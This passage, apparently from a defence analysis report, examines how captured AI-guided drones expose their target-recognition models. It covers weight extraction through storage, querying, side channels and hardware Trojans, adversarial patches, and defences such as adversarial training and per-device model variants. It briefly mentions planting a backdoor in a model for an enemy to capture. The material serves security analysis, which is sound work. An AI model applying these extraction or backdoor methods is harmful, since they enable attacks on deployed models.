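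A Ukrainian forensic team examined wreckage from this strike and others in the city. The drones carried cameras and an Nvidia Jetson Orin computer but no antennas. The computer's contents were not encrypted, so officials said they could see the terrain pictures the drone used to stay on course. They also said they had read code showing which kinds of object the developers had trained the drone to recognise and attack, including propane tanks.

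Nvidia confirmed the make of the computer from reporters' photographs of two recovered drones. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) notes that the original article does not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people. Ukrainian officials are the only source for what the computer contained. Their account matters because a drone that flies to fixed coordinates could also lack an antenna, so the list of objects is better evidence that the drone chose among targets.

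People in Zaporizhzhia have since propped plastic sheeting at odd angles around propane tanks to confuse image recognition, according to Tom's Hardware. Spider's Web's *Maszyna sama wybrała cel i zabiła. Ten dzień zapisze się w historii* (2026) describes the sheeting only as residents' own attempt at defence, and neither outlet links it to the forensic work. Residents could have learned what the drones were targeting from the strikes rather than from the target list, since air-defence officials in the city had noticed the drones aiming at pumps and propane tanks. Neither outlet gives evidence that the sheeting works.

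### A target list is not a copy of the model

The officials described reading terrain pictures and a list of targets. They did not report extracting the model's weights or running the model on their own computer. The list shows that the drone looks for propane tanks, but learning from which angles it misses a tank, or which other objects it mistakes for one, requires running the model on many pictures.

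A working copy of a model requires the weights, the network's structure and the processing before and after the network runs, such as how the software shrinks each frame and which output number stands for which class. The drone had no radio link, so it must have carried all of this. If the rest of the storage was readable, the weights probably were too, and the examiners may have a full copy. An army with a full copy would have good reason not to announce it.

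Even a full copy would not show how the developers trained the model. Vadym Kushnikov, a drone expert at the Kharkiv Aviation Institute, told Kramer that the developers had trained it in virtual reality to track specific objects, so they may have relied on computer-generated scenes.

### Five routes to a copy

The table lists the main ways to obtain a model, roughly from easiest to hardest. The order is a judgement, not a measurement.

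| Route | What the opponent needs | What the opponent gets |
|---|---|---|
| Reading unprotected storage | One weapon with its storage intact | The exact model |
| Training an imitation | A captured computer that still runs and shows its answers | A model that behaves similarly |
| Theft from a developer or server | A way into the network, or a dishonest employee | The exact model, perhaps with training images |
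| Reading power or electromagnetic traces | A working computer, a laboratory and knowledge of the model's structure | On real hardware so far, some weights, mostly from the first layers |
| Tampered hardware | Influence over the chip's design or manufacture, and a receiver near the weapon | A nearly exact model |

The easiest way to take a model is to read it from unprotected storage, because a weapon's onboard computer needs a complete copy every time it starts. Phones have the same weakness. *SoK* (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a review of attacks on AI models stored on phones, describes model files in a standard format that contain the structure, the weights, the expected input format and often the labels. If the file is encrypted, an attacker can instead try to copy the model from memory while it runs, since the processor normally has to decrypt the weights to use them.

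Unlike a phone app, which its owner can restart at will, a crashed drone may never start again. But drones often share parts, so experience with one can help investigators examine others. Ukrainian investigators have linked the Jetson Orin computer to four Russian weapon families. The newest is the S-71M cruise missile, whose module dates from March 2025, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone*. Laboratories can also practise on new Jetson Orins, which are sold to the public for a few hundred dollars.

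Theft from the developer is hard to rank because its difficulty depends on the developer's security, not on the weapon. Stealing a model from a small workshop that emails model files to drone units may be easier than extracting one from a crashed drone, while stealing one from a classified network may be harder than any other method in the table. A successful theft can also yield more than a capture, including training images, test results and model versions not yet used on any drone.

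### Training an imitation on the model's answers

An opponent who cannot read the weights may still be able to copy the model's behaviour by feeding it many pictures, recording its answers and training a new network to give the same ones. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) call the result a substitute model in *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses*. An attacker can use it as the surrogate on which to compute adversarial examples. The attacker can also use early answers to choose later pictures. For example, if the model labels one picture "tank" and a very similar one "truck", pictures between the two show more precisely where the boundary between those labels lies.

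Zhao and colleagues use "fidelity" to mean how closely the imitation matches the original, which is different from accuracy. Suppose the original and the imitation each label 90 of 100 test pictures correctly. If they make their ten mistakes on different pictures, they disagree on 20 of the 100. The imitation is then as accurate as the original but reproduces none of its mistakes, which are what an opponent most wants to know.

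Someone who captures a weapon's computer can query its model without the per-query charges and monitoring that online services can use to protect theirs. At 30 frames a second, the computer would label 108,000 pictures an hour. Zhao and colleagues report that researchers have shown they can reconstruct object-detection models for self-driving cars from their outputs alone, and those models do a similar job to a drone's detector.

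To copy a model by imitation, an opponent has to see its outputs. Software that outputs every detection box and its confidence reveals much more about each picture than software that outputs only steering commands. Someone who can feed pictures to a captured computer and read its detailed output can often read the model file too, so imitation is most useful when the storage is locked but the computer still works.

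### Reading weights from power use

A processor's power use and electromagnetic emissions vary slightly with the numbers it handles. Since the 1990s, researchers have used these variations to recover secret keys from devices such as smart cards. More recently, several teams have used them to recover a small number of a neural network's weights, usually from the first layers.

Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues (2026), in *ML Models Are Not Ciphers*, tested whether the method could recover a whole trained network. It relies on the running sum that a network keeps as it works through its weights:

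new sum = old sum + weight × input

The attacker knows the input picture and the network's structure but not its weights. For each possible value of the first weight, a program predicts how many bits in the processor would flip when the running sum changes. It does this for thousands of pictures and picks the value whose predictions best match the traces, which are recordings of power use during each run. The study's 16-bit number format has about 35,000 values between −5 and 5 to try. The program then moves on to the next weight, and after finishing a layer it can calculate the inputs to the next one.

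The researchers simulated the attack instead of measuring a real chip, and first gave the attacker noise-free traces. They counted how many traces the attacker needed to build a copy as accurate as the original.

| Target | Layers | Weights | Noise-free traces needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small image classifier | 8 | 550,000 | About 5,000 |
| VGG-11 | 11 | 9.7 million | About 20,000 |
| ResNet-18 | 21 | 11 million | More than 200,000 |

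By comparison, the same simulation recovered the full key of AES, a standard cipher, with fewer than ten traces. The number of traces needed depends much more on the number of layers than on the number of weights, since VGG-11 and ResNet-18 have nearly the same number of weights. The researchers found that the number of traces grows exponentially with depth. The failed attempt on ResNet-18 would have cost more than $5,000 in rented computing. Small versions of YOLOv5, the detector that Russia's V2U drone reportedly runs, have about 60 layers with weights, so this method would probably need far more traces.

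The attack is difficult partly because a network discards detail as it works towards an answer. In its deeper layers, many different pictures produce similar numbers, so the attacker has less variation to compare. A cipher, by contrast, scrambles its data more at every step. Pictures like those the network was trained on gave better results than random ones, which would suit an army with plenty of footage of its own vehicles.

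Rounding also makes the weights harder to identify. In the 16-bit format, neighbouring numbers between 8 and 16 are about 0.008 apart. If the running sum is 8, adding either 0.0030 or 0.0035 leaves it at 8, so the power use is the same for both and an attacker cannot use it to tell which weight is right.

### An approximate copy is much easier to get

Even with 150,000 perfect traces, the researchers could not recover every weight of the eight-layer classifier exactly. With about 5,000, they could make a copy that had small errors but matched the original's accuracy of about 84%. Many of the errors affect only the last digits of a weight, and later steps in the network often round them away.

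Adversarial examples computed on this approximate copy fooled the original model as often as those computed on an exact copy. An opponent who wants to attack the model therefore has little reason to copy it exactly.

Recovering only some of a network's layers also helps an opponent. In noise-free tests, the researchers kept the early layers they had recovered and retrained the rest on labelled pictures. This took fewer pictures than training a whole network, and adversarial examples computed on the result transferred better to the original. An opponent could therefore take the first layers from power traces and learn the rest from pictures.

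### Noise is the main obstacle

Real measurements contain noise from the rest of the chip and from the equipment. With a small amount of simulated noise, copying the eight-layer classifier took about 200,000 traces instead of 5,000. Doubling the noise raised the number to about 400,000, and with four times the original noise, 800,000 traces were not enough.

The researchers estimated that realistic noise is more than 50 times higher still. They could not read this level directly from earlier physical measurements, so they adjusted their simulation until its results matched an earlier attack on real hardware. At that level, an attack using 12.24 million traces recovered only 34% of the 864 weights in the first layer of a trained EfficientNet-B0 network, and under 2% of the weights in the second.

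The earlier attack looked more successful partly because it was easier. Its target had random weights instead of trained ones, and the attacker was given the correct values of everything that came before each weight. Under those conditions, the simulated attack recovered 86% of the first layer at the same noise level. Claims that drone computers leak their models through power use should therefore be checked for what information the attacker was given.

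If a captured computer ran the model 30 times a second, it would produce 12.24 million traces in less than five days. But even this many traces do not recover the first layer. Qaiss and colleagues think that better equipment and more traces are unlikely to be enough, and that a full copy under real conditions will need new techniques.

Their result may not apply to every drone, because they studied models that use 16-bit numbers with a fractional part, and developers often convert small models to 8-bit whole numbers to make them run faster. They say these whole-number models may be easier to attack, but did not test any. They also left out other physical methods, such as disturbing a chip until it makes revealing errors.

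### Chips altered to leak the model

An opponent could also tamper with the chip before the weapon is built. In *Stealing AI Model Weights Through Covert Communication Channels*, Barbaza, Díaz-Rizo and colleagues (2025) demonstrated a hardware Trojan, which is a hidden change to a chip's circuits. It reads the model's weights from memory and hides them in the device's ordinary Wi-Fi transmissions.

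Wi-Fi sends data in frames, each of which starts with a fixed pattern that helps the receiver synchronise. The Trojan encodes one byte of the model in each frame by slightly weakening selected parts of this pattern. In tests, a modified receiver could read the bytes, and an ordinary receiver worked as well as before. The Trojan increased the share of the test chip's logic in use from 31% to 32%, so it would be hard to find by inspecting the chip.

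YOLO11n, a small detector of 10.5 million bytes, leaked in 56 minutes at about 3,100 bytes a second. When the signal was weak, the receiver needed nine copies to correct errors, which would take more than eight hours. Storing each weight in one byte instead of four would cut the time for one copy to about 14 minutes, short enough to fit within many drone flights.

The demonstration did not include an AI processor, and the researchers supplied the weights from outside. A real attack would need the cooperation of the chip's designer or manufacturer. Nvidia does not sell the Jetson in Russia, so Russian forces get it through resellers, who would find it very hard to alter a chip's circuits.

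The device also has to transmit, and the listener has to be within range, typically somewhat more than 100 metres outdoors for Wi-Fi. This method would not have worked on the drones in the Zaporizhzhia attack, because they sent no radio signals in which to hide the model. A workshop where drones connect to Wi-Fi for updates would be a more likely place to listen than the battlefield.

### When the weapon is expected to be lost

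Most attack drones do not return, and the enemy captures some of them intact. Ukrainian officials told Kramer that some of the AI-guided drones Russia tested did not explode and stayed intact. Ukrinform's *In Zaporizhzhia, Russian Molniya caught in anti-drone net* describes a Molniya tangled in one of more than a hundred net tunnels over main roads in the region, but does not mention whether the drone carried a recognition model.

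The opponent needs only one readable copy. If each drone has a probability q of landing with its storage intact and n drones carry the same model, the chance that at least one copy gets through is:

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If one drone in a hundred lands intact, the chance of losing a readable copy of the model is about 10% after 10 launches, 63% after 100, and above 99.99% after 1,000. Making drones ten times less likely to survive a crash only delays this, since the chance would still reach 63% after 1,000 launches. A commander can keep a model secret for a single raid, but not for a long campaign with thousands of drones that store it unprotected.

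Encryption can block the easiest route, leaving the opponent with slower ones such as building an imitation. How much this helps depends on how often the army retrains the model. If it retrains every month and the opponent needs three months to build an imitation, the copy will always be out of date. The copy may still be useful, because the new version has probably been trained on many of the same images, so an attack that works on the old version may also work on the new one. If the army uses the same model for a year, the opponent has nine months to exploit the copy.

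## What can an adversary do with a copy of the model?

An army with a working copy of its opponent's target-recognition model can learn what the weapon looks for, test disguises against the model as often as it likes, use its weights to calculate attacks on it, and reuse or retrain it for its own weapons. The first two require only images and a computer that can run the model.

### Learning what the weapon finds and misses

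Ukrainian officials reported reading a list of targets from the drones in Zaporizhzhia. With a working copy of the model, examiners can also find the distances and angles at which its confidence score for a fuel tank falls below the weapon's threshold. If the model mistakes harmless objects for targets, they can warn the people who live or work near those objects.

A copy may also reveal to an adversary what its opponent's intelligence services have seen. If the model reliably recognises a vehicle that entered service a few months earlier, its developers have probably obtained pictures of that vehicle. The adversary would first have to rule out that the model is confusing the new vehicle with an older one of similar shape.

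An army with a copy of the model can test its camouflage directly, for example by comparing 20 kinds of net from 50 angles in 10 kinds of weather. A computer running the model at 30 pictures a second would label those 10,000 pictures in under six minutes, though taking the photographs would be slower. Without a copy, the army can judge its camouflage only by which vehicles the enemy hits, and a vehicle that survives may never have come into a drone's view. Testing on a copy works for ordinary nets, paint and decoys as well as for computed patterns. But it shows only how the model labels the pictures, and a disguise that fools the model may still be obvious to a human operator or an infrared camera.

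An opponent who captures a weapon's computer can search for inputs that fool the model even if the weights stay locked inside. *Mitigating Adversarial Attacks by Distributing Different Copies to Different Buyers* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2021) considers a buyer of a self-driving car who wants to mislead someone else's car of the same model. Some attacks need only the network's output label and search for a working alteration by trying perhaps 10,000 inputs. The buyer could not feed that many inputs to a stranger's car, so they test them on their own. Likewise, an opponent can run these tests on a captured drone but not on one in flight.

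### How much the weights add to a calculated attack

Zhang and colleagues at RAND measured how much each piece of knowledge helps an attacker. They trained a small network to sort 32-by-32-pixel colour photographs into ten classes, such as cars, ships and dogs, and it labelled 73% of them correctly. They used the gradient-sign method to alter 10,000 pictures that the network had not seen. An attacker without the weights first had to train a substitute network and use it to calculate the alterations.

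| What the attacker had | Fall in accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Weights and structure | 65 points | 8% |
| Training pictures and structure | 63 points | 10% |
| Structure only | 58 points | 15% |
| Training pictures only | 57 points | 16% |
| None of these | 55 points | 18% |

Having the weights made attacks only two percentage points more effective for an attacker who already had the training pictures and the network's structure, and ten points more effective for one who had neither. When the researchers blurred the pictures the second attacker trained on, to imitate an army with a different camera, the network's accuracy under attack rose only from 18% to 20%.

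One reason for the small gap is that there was little accuracy left to lose. Random guessing among ten classes is right 10% of the time, and the attacker with no knowledge had already reduced the network's accuracy to near that level. Zhang and colleagues also suggest that the pictures in this public collection are so alike that any network trained on them learns much the same thing. Even the pictures used by the attacker with no knowledge apparently came from another part of the same collection. An army that has never seen its opponent's drone footage would probably build a worse stand-in.

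The attacker could also change every pixel by computer, and with that much freedom an alteration can work even if the stand-in is only roughly right. In the study of power traces, Qaiss and colleagues used a stronger attack of 75 small steps and got better results with the exact weights than with a stand-in trained from scratch.

The RAND test makes it hard to judge how much an attacker gains from knowing the model's structure. Zhang and colleagues list 64 hidden layers for the target network in their text but three in a note, so it is unclear how far off the attacker's guess of 32 was. They warn that results will vary from case to case and recommend that the Pentagon run the same test on models it uses.

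### Detectors and printed patterns

Knowledge of the model may matter more for detectors than for the small networks in RAND's test, because detector designs differ more. *AdvSerial* (2026) reports on patches meant to hide pedestrians from roadside cameras. A patch computed on YOLOv5 succeeded 87% of the time against YOLOv2, an older detector of the same family, but patches computed on YOLO detectors succeeded only 4% to 30% of the time against Faster R-CNN, which has a different design. Patches computed on a third type of detector, D-DETR, worked on YOLO models about 74% of the time, while patches computed on YOLO models worked on D-DETR only 16% to 62% of the time.

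On these figures, an attacker who knows only which family a weapon's detector belongs to has much of the benefit of a copy. However, *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) reports strong transfer between YOLO detectors and Faster R-CNN in both directions, using a new method designed to improve transfer. If such methods work as well on military models, keeping a detector's design secret gives less protection.

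A printed pattern has less margin for error than a digital change to every pixel, so having the exact weights could determine whether the pattern works. But as RAND's test with the Jeep showed, knowing the weights doesn't help when the pattern is too small for the camera to resolve.

A copy of the model also lets an adversary discover in advance where a disguise fails. An army can photograph a painted lorry from 50 metres, run the pictures through the copy and find that the paint doesn't stop the model from recognising the lorry. Without the copy, it might learn this only when a drone hit the lorry.

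### One captured drone exposes the others

Armies usually load the same model onto every drone of a type. An input that fools one copy fools every identical copy, so an attack developed on a single captured drone works on every drone that runs the model.

Weapons that carry the same model tend to fail together. Suppose an army sends four drones at a tank whose disguise fools a detector half the time. If the drones carry models whose mistakes are unrelated, all four miss the tank only once in 16 attempts. If they carry the same model and see the tank from the same side, all four miss it half the time. Real drones approach from different angles, so the chance that all four miss would fall somewhere between these two figures.

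*Model Exposure on One Device Endangers Others* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies the same problem in mobile apps. An app store delivers an identical model to every phone, so an attacker can unpack the app on one phone, calculate an attack there and use it against the rest. The researchers tested ordinary image classifiers on public image datasets and did not test weapons or military models.

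In tests, two existing defences gave some protection when the attacker had no access to the defended model. One was adversarial training, which adds attacked pictures to the training set so that the network learns to label them correctly. The other was a network with random layers, which does not always produce the same result for the same picture. When the attacker had an identical copy of the model, adversarial training stopped none of the attacks from carrying over to other devices. The random network stopped at most 5%, and under 1% when the attacker could try ten times, because one of the attempts almost always got through.

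The zero for adversarial training seems to be based only on attacks that had already worked on the first device, and such attacks must also work on an identical second one. Adversarial training can still make a working attack harder to find, but the result shows that it does nothing to stop a successful attack from working on other identical devices.

Only retraining the network with different settings helped. It stopped 44% of attacks when the alterations were small and 30% when they were large. Retraining a separate network for every device would be expensive.

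### A different variant for each device

As an alternative that needs fewer resources, Zhang, Chen and colleagues developed VeilNN, which turns one trained network into many variants. It adds groups of artificial neurons whose effects cancel out, so the network's outputs stay the same at first. It then shifts the weights slightly, in a way meant to be hard to undo, and splits, adds or merges layers so that each variant also has a different structure.

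On average, 49% of attacks calculated on one device failed on the others, with failure rates from 44% to 58% across five attack methods. An attack nearly always carries over to an identical copy, so using variants cut the success of attacks roughly in half. The variants were about 3% less accurate than the original network on normal pictures.

Halving a disguise's success rate against each weapon could more than halve its chance of fooling a whole group. If the variants failed independently, a disguise that fools each one 51% of the time would fool all four drones in the earlier example about once in 15 attempts. Their failures probably would not be independent, because all the variants are derived from the same network.

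That common origin is also the main weakness of the method. An attacker with the original network fooled 80% of the variants, while an attacker with one device's variant fooled 46%. A developer who gives every drone a different variant would still have to guard the original closely. An opponent who recovers many crashed drones could also compare their variants statistically. Zhang, Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this could help to reconstruct the original weights, and they vary the layers partly to prevent it.

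Zhang, Xu and colleagues got more encouraging results in an earlier study of a traffic-sign classifier. Attacks carried over only 6.5% of the time between independently trained copies, and 0.5% of the time when the researchers rewrote each copy's weights to create different weak spots. In the VeilNN study, 56% to 70% of attacks carried over between retrained networks. Part of the difference may arise because the traffic-sign test used attacks that look for the smallest change that works. A change that barely fools one copy can easily fail on another, and an attacker who expects this can make a larger one. In the traffic-sign study too, protection weakened gradually as several buyers pooled their copies.

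### How long a copy stays useful

After the owner replaces a captured model, an adversary can still use the old copy to develop attacks on the new one, though with less success. In *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025) measured this drop on a network that Google used to identify the types of files attached to emails. Its weights were public, so an attacker had an exact copy. Small changes to a file fooled that exact copy 90% of the time, but changes of the same size fooled a retrained network only 35% of the time. When the attackers trained several substitute networks and searched for changes that fooled all of them, their success rate rose close to that of a direct attack.

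These figures allow a rough estimate for a weapon. Suppose an opponent needs 40 days after each new model appears to capture a drone, read its storage, calculate a pattern and paint it on vehicles. Until then, the opponent's patterns come from an older version and work 35% of the time. Afterwards they work 90% of the time, until the owner replaces the model again. If R is the number of days between replacements, and R is more than 40, the average success rate is:

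(35% × 40 + 90% × (R − 40)) / R

| Model replaced every | Average success of the patterns |
|---|---|
| 30 days | 35% |
| 60 days | 53% |
| 180 days | 78% |
| 365 days | 84% |

The percentages come from a file classifier and would be different for a painted vehicle seen from a drone. The pattern in the table is more reliable than its numbers. The owner gains most by replacing the model slightly faster than the opponent can exploit it, and replacing it even faster adds no benefit in this simple calculation.

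RAND's estimates suggest that such a pace is possible but demanding. Zhang and colleagues estimate that sending out a software update takes hours, developing a countermeasure takes days to weeks, and training personnel takes weeks. They give no fixed time for noticing an attack, because a model that misses a target raises no alarm. An owner who waits for signs of trouble may therefore wait a long time, and an army that loses drones every day would do better to assume that the opponent already has the model. Keeping spare models, which RAND also tried, would speed up replacement. Drones in storage keep the old model until somebody updates them, so the age that matters is that of the oldest model still in use.

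Retraining on the same pictures often leaves the old weaknesses in place. Ding, Bhagoji and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Scalable and Robust Model Versioning*, argue that new starting weights or a new order of training pictures produce networks too similar to the leaked one. They instead added a different set of artificial pictures to each version's training data, so that each version learned some patterns of its own. On average, an attack developed on one version then worked on another 19% of the time for photographs of everyday objects, 13% for skin cancer images and 2% for faces. Accuracy on normal pictures barely changed.

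The protection weakened as more versions leaked. In the test on everyday objects, an attacker who had the first seven versions fooled the eighth 75% of the time. A filter that looked for inputs resembling attacks on earlier versions reduced this to 22.5%. The enemy would obtain many armies' models one version after another, since it will eventually recover drones carrying each new one.

Three other findings help to explain what an old copy still gives away:

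- Developers often start from the same public network. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) reports that attacks carry over much better between detectors that share this starting point. Retraining a weapon's model from the same public network probably preserves some of its weaknesses, even if all the footage is new.
- Hiding a vehicle is likely to outlast making it look like something specific. *Improving Sustainability of Adversarial Examples in Class-Incremental Learning* (2025) reports that attacks aimed at one chosen wrong label stop working after the owner adds new classes to the model. The study left out attacks that seek any wrong answer, on the grounds that a large enough change can still mislead the updated model.
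- A toughened model may be a better stand-in than an ordinary one. According to *Defense That Attacks* (2025), attacks calculated on adversarially trained networks carry over to other networks significantly better. An owner who hardens a model and then loses it may help the opponent attack its successors.

Some of what an adversary can learn from a copy does not depend on the weights. The classes, the size to which the software shrinks each image, and the smallest vehicle the detector can find tend to stay the same across versions, especially if the camera and onboard computer don't change.

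### Reusing the model

Samuel White, who studies military law at UNSW Canberra, argues in the Lieber Institute's *From War Booty to War Learning* (2026) that a captured model differs from a captured tank because its new owner can keep improving it. The captor can retrain the model on new data or install it in an unrelated weapon, and in White's view inherits years of the enemy's experience. White also notes that a captured vehicle or drone may hold only a small part of a system that relies on distant servers, while a seized server could yield many models and no weapons. A drone built to fly without a radio link can't rely on distant servers in flight, so capturing one avoids that limit.

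White's argument is weakest for the army most likely to capture the model, because the enemy trained it to find that army's vehicles. Drones that used the model unchanged would search for friendly tanks and would find enemy ones only where both sides use the same type. The army could keep the general parts of the network and retrain the rest on enemy vehicles. Qaiss and colleagues found, using partly recovered networks, that this takes fewer images than training from scratch. But public detectors offer a similar head start at no risk. The captured file does not include the enemy's training footage, which would probably be more useful than the model.

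An adversary that uses a captured model in its own weapons takes a risk, because the original owner has the exact weights and could use them to calculate attacks against those weapons. The owner could also plant a backdoor in a model and let the adversary capture it. Retraining reduces both risks but might not remove a backdoor.

The captor could use the model as a safety check. The model recognises the captor's own vehicles, so the captor's drones could run it alongside another model and avoid attacking anything it flags. This would work only where the two sides use different equipment, and the captor could more easily train such a check on photographs of its own vehicles.

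The model would be more useful to an armed group that is also fighting the captor, because it already recognizes the captor's vehicles. The file is easy to copy, but the captor has good reason not to share a model that finds its own tanks. The group would more likely get it from the original owner, from a leak, or by recovering a drone itself.

Cheap models could spread through capture, though this is probably not the main route. A group with some technical skill could train its own model on open-source data, as the Ukrainian company ZIR did. A captured model would save the group the work of collecting and labelling pictures, but it might perform badly in a new place, as Project Maven's early models did on unfamiliar terrain. A group without testing facilities might not notice. This is a serious risk for civilians, because an armed drone with a poor model still finds something to attack.

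## Which defences work, and what do they cost?

An army can harden the model so that fewer scenes mislead it, protect the weights so that fewer opponents can study it, or add sensors and people to catch the model's mistakes. Most of these defences reduce accuracy, take time or cost money on every mission, even when nobody attacks the model.

### Training on attacked pictures

Adversarial training lets a network practise against attacks while it learns. For each batch of pictures, the program first holds the weights fixed and searches for the small change to each picture that raises the loss most. It then holds the altered pictures fixed and adjusts the weights to lower the loss on them. Training therefore looks for the weights that minimise:

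average over all pictures of (the largest loss that any allowed change can cause)

If the search takes ten steps, each picture needs eleven gradient calculations instead of one. The hardened network also tends to do worse on ordinary pictures, because it learns to ignore fragile patterns that attackers exploit but that also help to tell classes apart. *ARMOR* (Wang, Lau and colleagues, 2026) reports that earlier work lost up to 20% of accuracy on ordinary pictures, and cites a 36% loss for one method used on detectors.

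Hardening a detector is worth this loss of accuracy on plain targets only if enough targets carry an adversarial pattern. Suppose an ordinary detector finds 90% of plain tanks and 30% of patterned ones, while a hardened detector finds 80% and 60%. The hardened detector finds more tanks overall only if more than a quarter of all tanks are patterned.

### Hardened radar models on small chips

Hardened networks often have to be wider or deeper to stay accurate, which is a problem for a small onboard computer. Wickramasinghe, Ye and colleagues (2026) tried to shrink such networks, used to classify cropped radar images, without losing the protection. Their study, *ARMOR*, shares its name with a different one by Wang and colleagues.

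Three networks were trained adversarially on the MSTAR images of military vehicles. The attack could change each pixel by up to about 3% of the brightness range.

| Network | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Attn-CNN | 97.6% | 75.7% |
| AlexNet | 92.3% | 75.4% |
| Two-Stream | 94.8% | 83.8% |

A program then removed groups of weights one at a time, starting with those that would save the most computing for the least harm, and stopped when accuracy under attack had fallen by a twentieth. Removing these weights and storing the rest in one byte each instead of four shrank AlexNet from 228 to 12.5 megabytes. Its accuracy under attack fell by only 2.3 percentage points, and its clean accuracy did not fall.

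The study therefore shows that a hardened model can fit on a small chip. It is less clear how much the hardening reduced accuracy, because every network in the comparison was adversarially trained. Zhang and colleagues at RAND report that ordinary networks have passed 99% on MSTAR, which suggests a loss of one to seven percentage points, though those networks had different designs. The attack is also unrealistic for the battlefield, since it alters individual pixels and an opponent on the ground can only add reflectors. Retraining did make RAND's radar detector robust to a reflector, but only one of a fixed size in a fixed place. On a harder set of ship images, with 500 training images, the study's hardened networks classified only 45% to 55% of images correctly before any attack.

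### Training a detector on a few hundred pictures

Wang and colleagues worked with overhead photographs and few labelled examples, a shortage that an army faces whenever the front moves. Adversarial training of a detector was highly unstable and gave bad results in every setting.

Their alternative changes the training pictures in two ways. It blacks out everything outside the labelled boxes, so the network cannot rely on the background, and it pastes a square of random pixels onto each car, so the network learns to ignore a square on the roof. Using random pixels avoids the computationally intensive search for squares that fool the network.

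A network trained only on blacked-out pictures can learn that anything not black is a car, and it then reports cars everywhere in real pictures. The researchers therefore trained first on ordinary pictures, then on blacked-out ones, and finally on a mixture of both.

The test used 843 images from a camera above a side street, 780 of them for training. The table gives the average confidence that a YOLOv3 detector assigned to the cars. The usual threshold for a detection is 0.5. In the last column, the attacker had access to the defended model, as an opponent with a captured drone would.

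| Training | No patch | Patch computed without the defended model | Patch computed on the defended model |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training on this street | 0.83 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Street pictures with simulated weather | 0.96 | 0.36 | 0.14 |
| The same, with random squares | 0.96 | 0.52 | 0.25 |
| The same, then blacked-out backgrounds | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.59 |
| All three phases | 0.92 | 0.73 | 0.62 |

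Blacking out the background provided most of the protection against an attacker who has the model. The last phase mainly removed the false positives. Performance on clean inputs fell slightly, from 0.96 to 0.92.

Earlier defences scored between 0.31 and 0.48 against the patch computed without the defended model, and between 0.14 and 0.30 against the other patch. The new method scored 0.32 higher than the best of them. One earlier defence looks for patches and masks them. In one example it found only one of two patches, and the detector still missed the car whose patch was masked. Another compressed the image to destroy fine detail, but this failed because attackers already make printed patches smooth.

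An average score of 0.62 still leaves some cars undetected. The scores had a standard deviation of 0.20, so if they followed a bell curve, about 27% of the cars would fall below 0.5, compared with about 8% for an attacker without the model. The most damaging version of the attack tested, which started from a random pattern, lowered the average to 0.48. An attacker who kept searching might lower it further.

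The defence still worked in some less controlled conditions. On 541 drone pictures of a car park, the defended model's confidence was 0.90 without a patch and 0.71 against an attacker with access to the model. With a printed patch on a real car's roof, its confidence was 0.75, compared with 0.38 for a model trained in the ordinary way. But in a motion-blur test with palm-sized toy cars, the defended model scored only 0.65 on cars without a patch, while the ordinary model scored 0.95. Wang and colleagues suspect that a network forced to rely on the car itself is affected more when the car looks different from those in training.

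Two gaps in the testing matter for weapons. The attacker who made the printed patches did not have the defended model, so nobody has physically tested the defence against an attacker who has captured that model. The 63 test images also came from the same street as the training images, an advantage that a drone crossing new ground would not have.

### Why guarantees are rare

Each of these results covers only the attacks tried. A certified defence instead comes with a proof that, for a given picture, no change within a stated limit can alter the model's answer.

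Randomised smoothing is one way to get such a proof. The program makes many copies of the picture, adds different random noise to each, runs the network on all of them and combines the answers. A small change to the original barely shifts the mix of noisy copies, so if the answers agree by a wide margin, the change cannot overturn the result. But the method needs thousands of runs per frame. At 33 milliseconds a run, 2,000 runs would take more than a minute, while a drone's camera delivers a new frame every 33 milliseconds.

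The proof also doesn't cover printed patches, because it assumes a small change spread over the whole picture, and a patch can change a small area by any amount. In Wang and colleagues' tests, smoothing was the only defence that performed poorly even against a patch of random pixels, with an average confidence of 0.46.

ObjectSeeker, a certified detector designed to resist patch attacks, runs on copies of the image with different parts masked, so that at least one copy should show the object without the patch. Several patches, or one large patch, defeat this defence, and it can't mask a pattern that covers a whole vehicle without hiding the vehicle too. Detectors are harder to certify than classifiers because a proof has to cover where the object is as well as what it is.

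Even a perfect robustness certificate would guarantee only that a model's classification stays the same when its input is altered within set limits. The classification could still be wrong, so a model that mistakes a bus for a troop carrier could be certified as robust on that image.

### Scrambling the input

The RAND team tried a cruder approach, shuffling the pixels of every picture in a secret order before the network processes it. This breaks up any attack computed for ordinary pictures. Zhang and colleagues found that shuffling made attacks much less effective however much the attacker knew about the model. But it also reduced the network's accuracy by 20%, because networks of this type recognise shapes from neighbouring pixels, which shuffling separates.

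The weapon would have to carry the secret shuffling order. An opponent who recovered that order could account for the shuffling when calculating an attack, and the owner would still bear the 20% penalty.

### Several sensors and several scales

Combining sensors should make deception harder, because a printed pattern does not fool a radar and a radar reflector does not hide a warm engine. How much harder depends on the rule for combining their outputs. Suppose three sensors each miss 10% of tanks and wrongly flag 5% of harmless vehicles, and their mistakes are unrelated.

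| Rule for reporting a tank | Tanks missed | Harmless vehicles flagged |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor alone | 10% | 5% |
| Any one of three | 0.1% | 14.3% |
| At least two of three | 2.8% | 0.7% |
| All three | 27.1% | 0.01% |

The two-of-three rule does better than a single sensor in both columns. Among 1,000 vehicles, 50 of them hostile, it would raise the share of correct flags from 49% to about 88%.

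If a system with three sensors reports a target only when all three agree, an opponent can hide a tank by fooling any one of them. If any one sensor can raise the alarm, a decoy needs to fool only one. The main advantage of a majority rule is that an opponent must fool two sensors, whether to hide a tank or to pass off a decoy as real.

A majority vote among sensors relies on the weak assumption that their mistakes are unrelated. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with the crash on 18 March 2018 in which a test car run by Uber killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The car had a camera, a radar and a lidar, which measures distance with laser light. The woman was pushing a bicycle across the road at night, away from any crossing, and two of the three sensor systems failed to recognise her correctly. The scene was unusual for both, so a majority vote would have failed.

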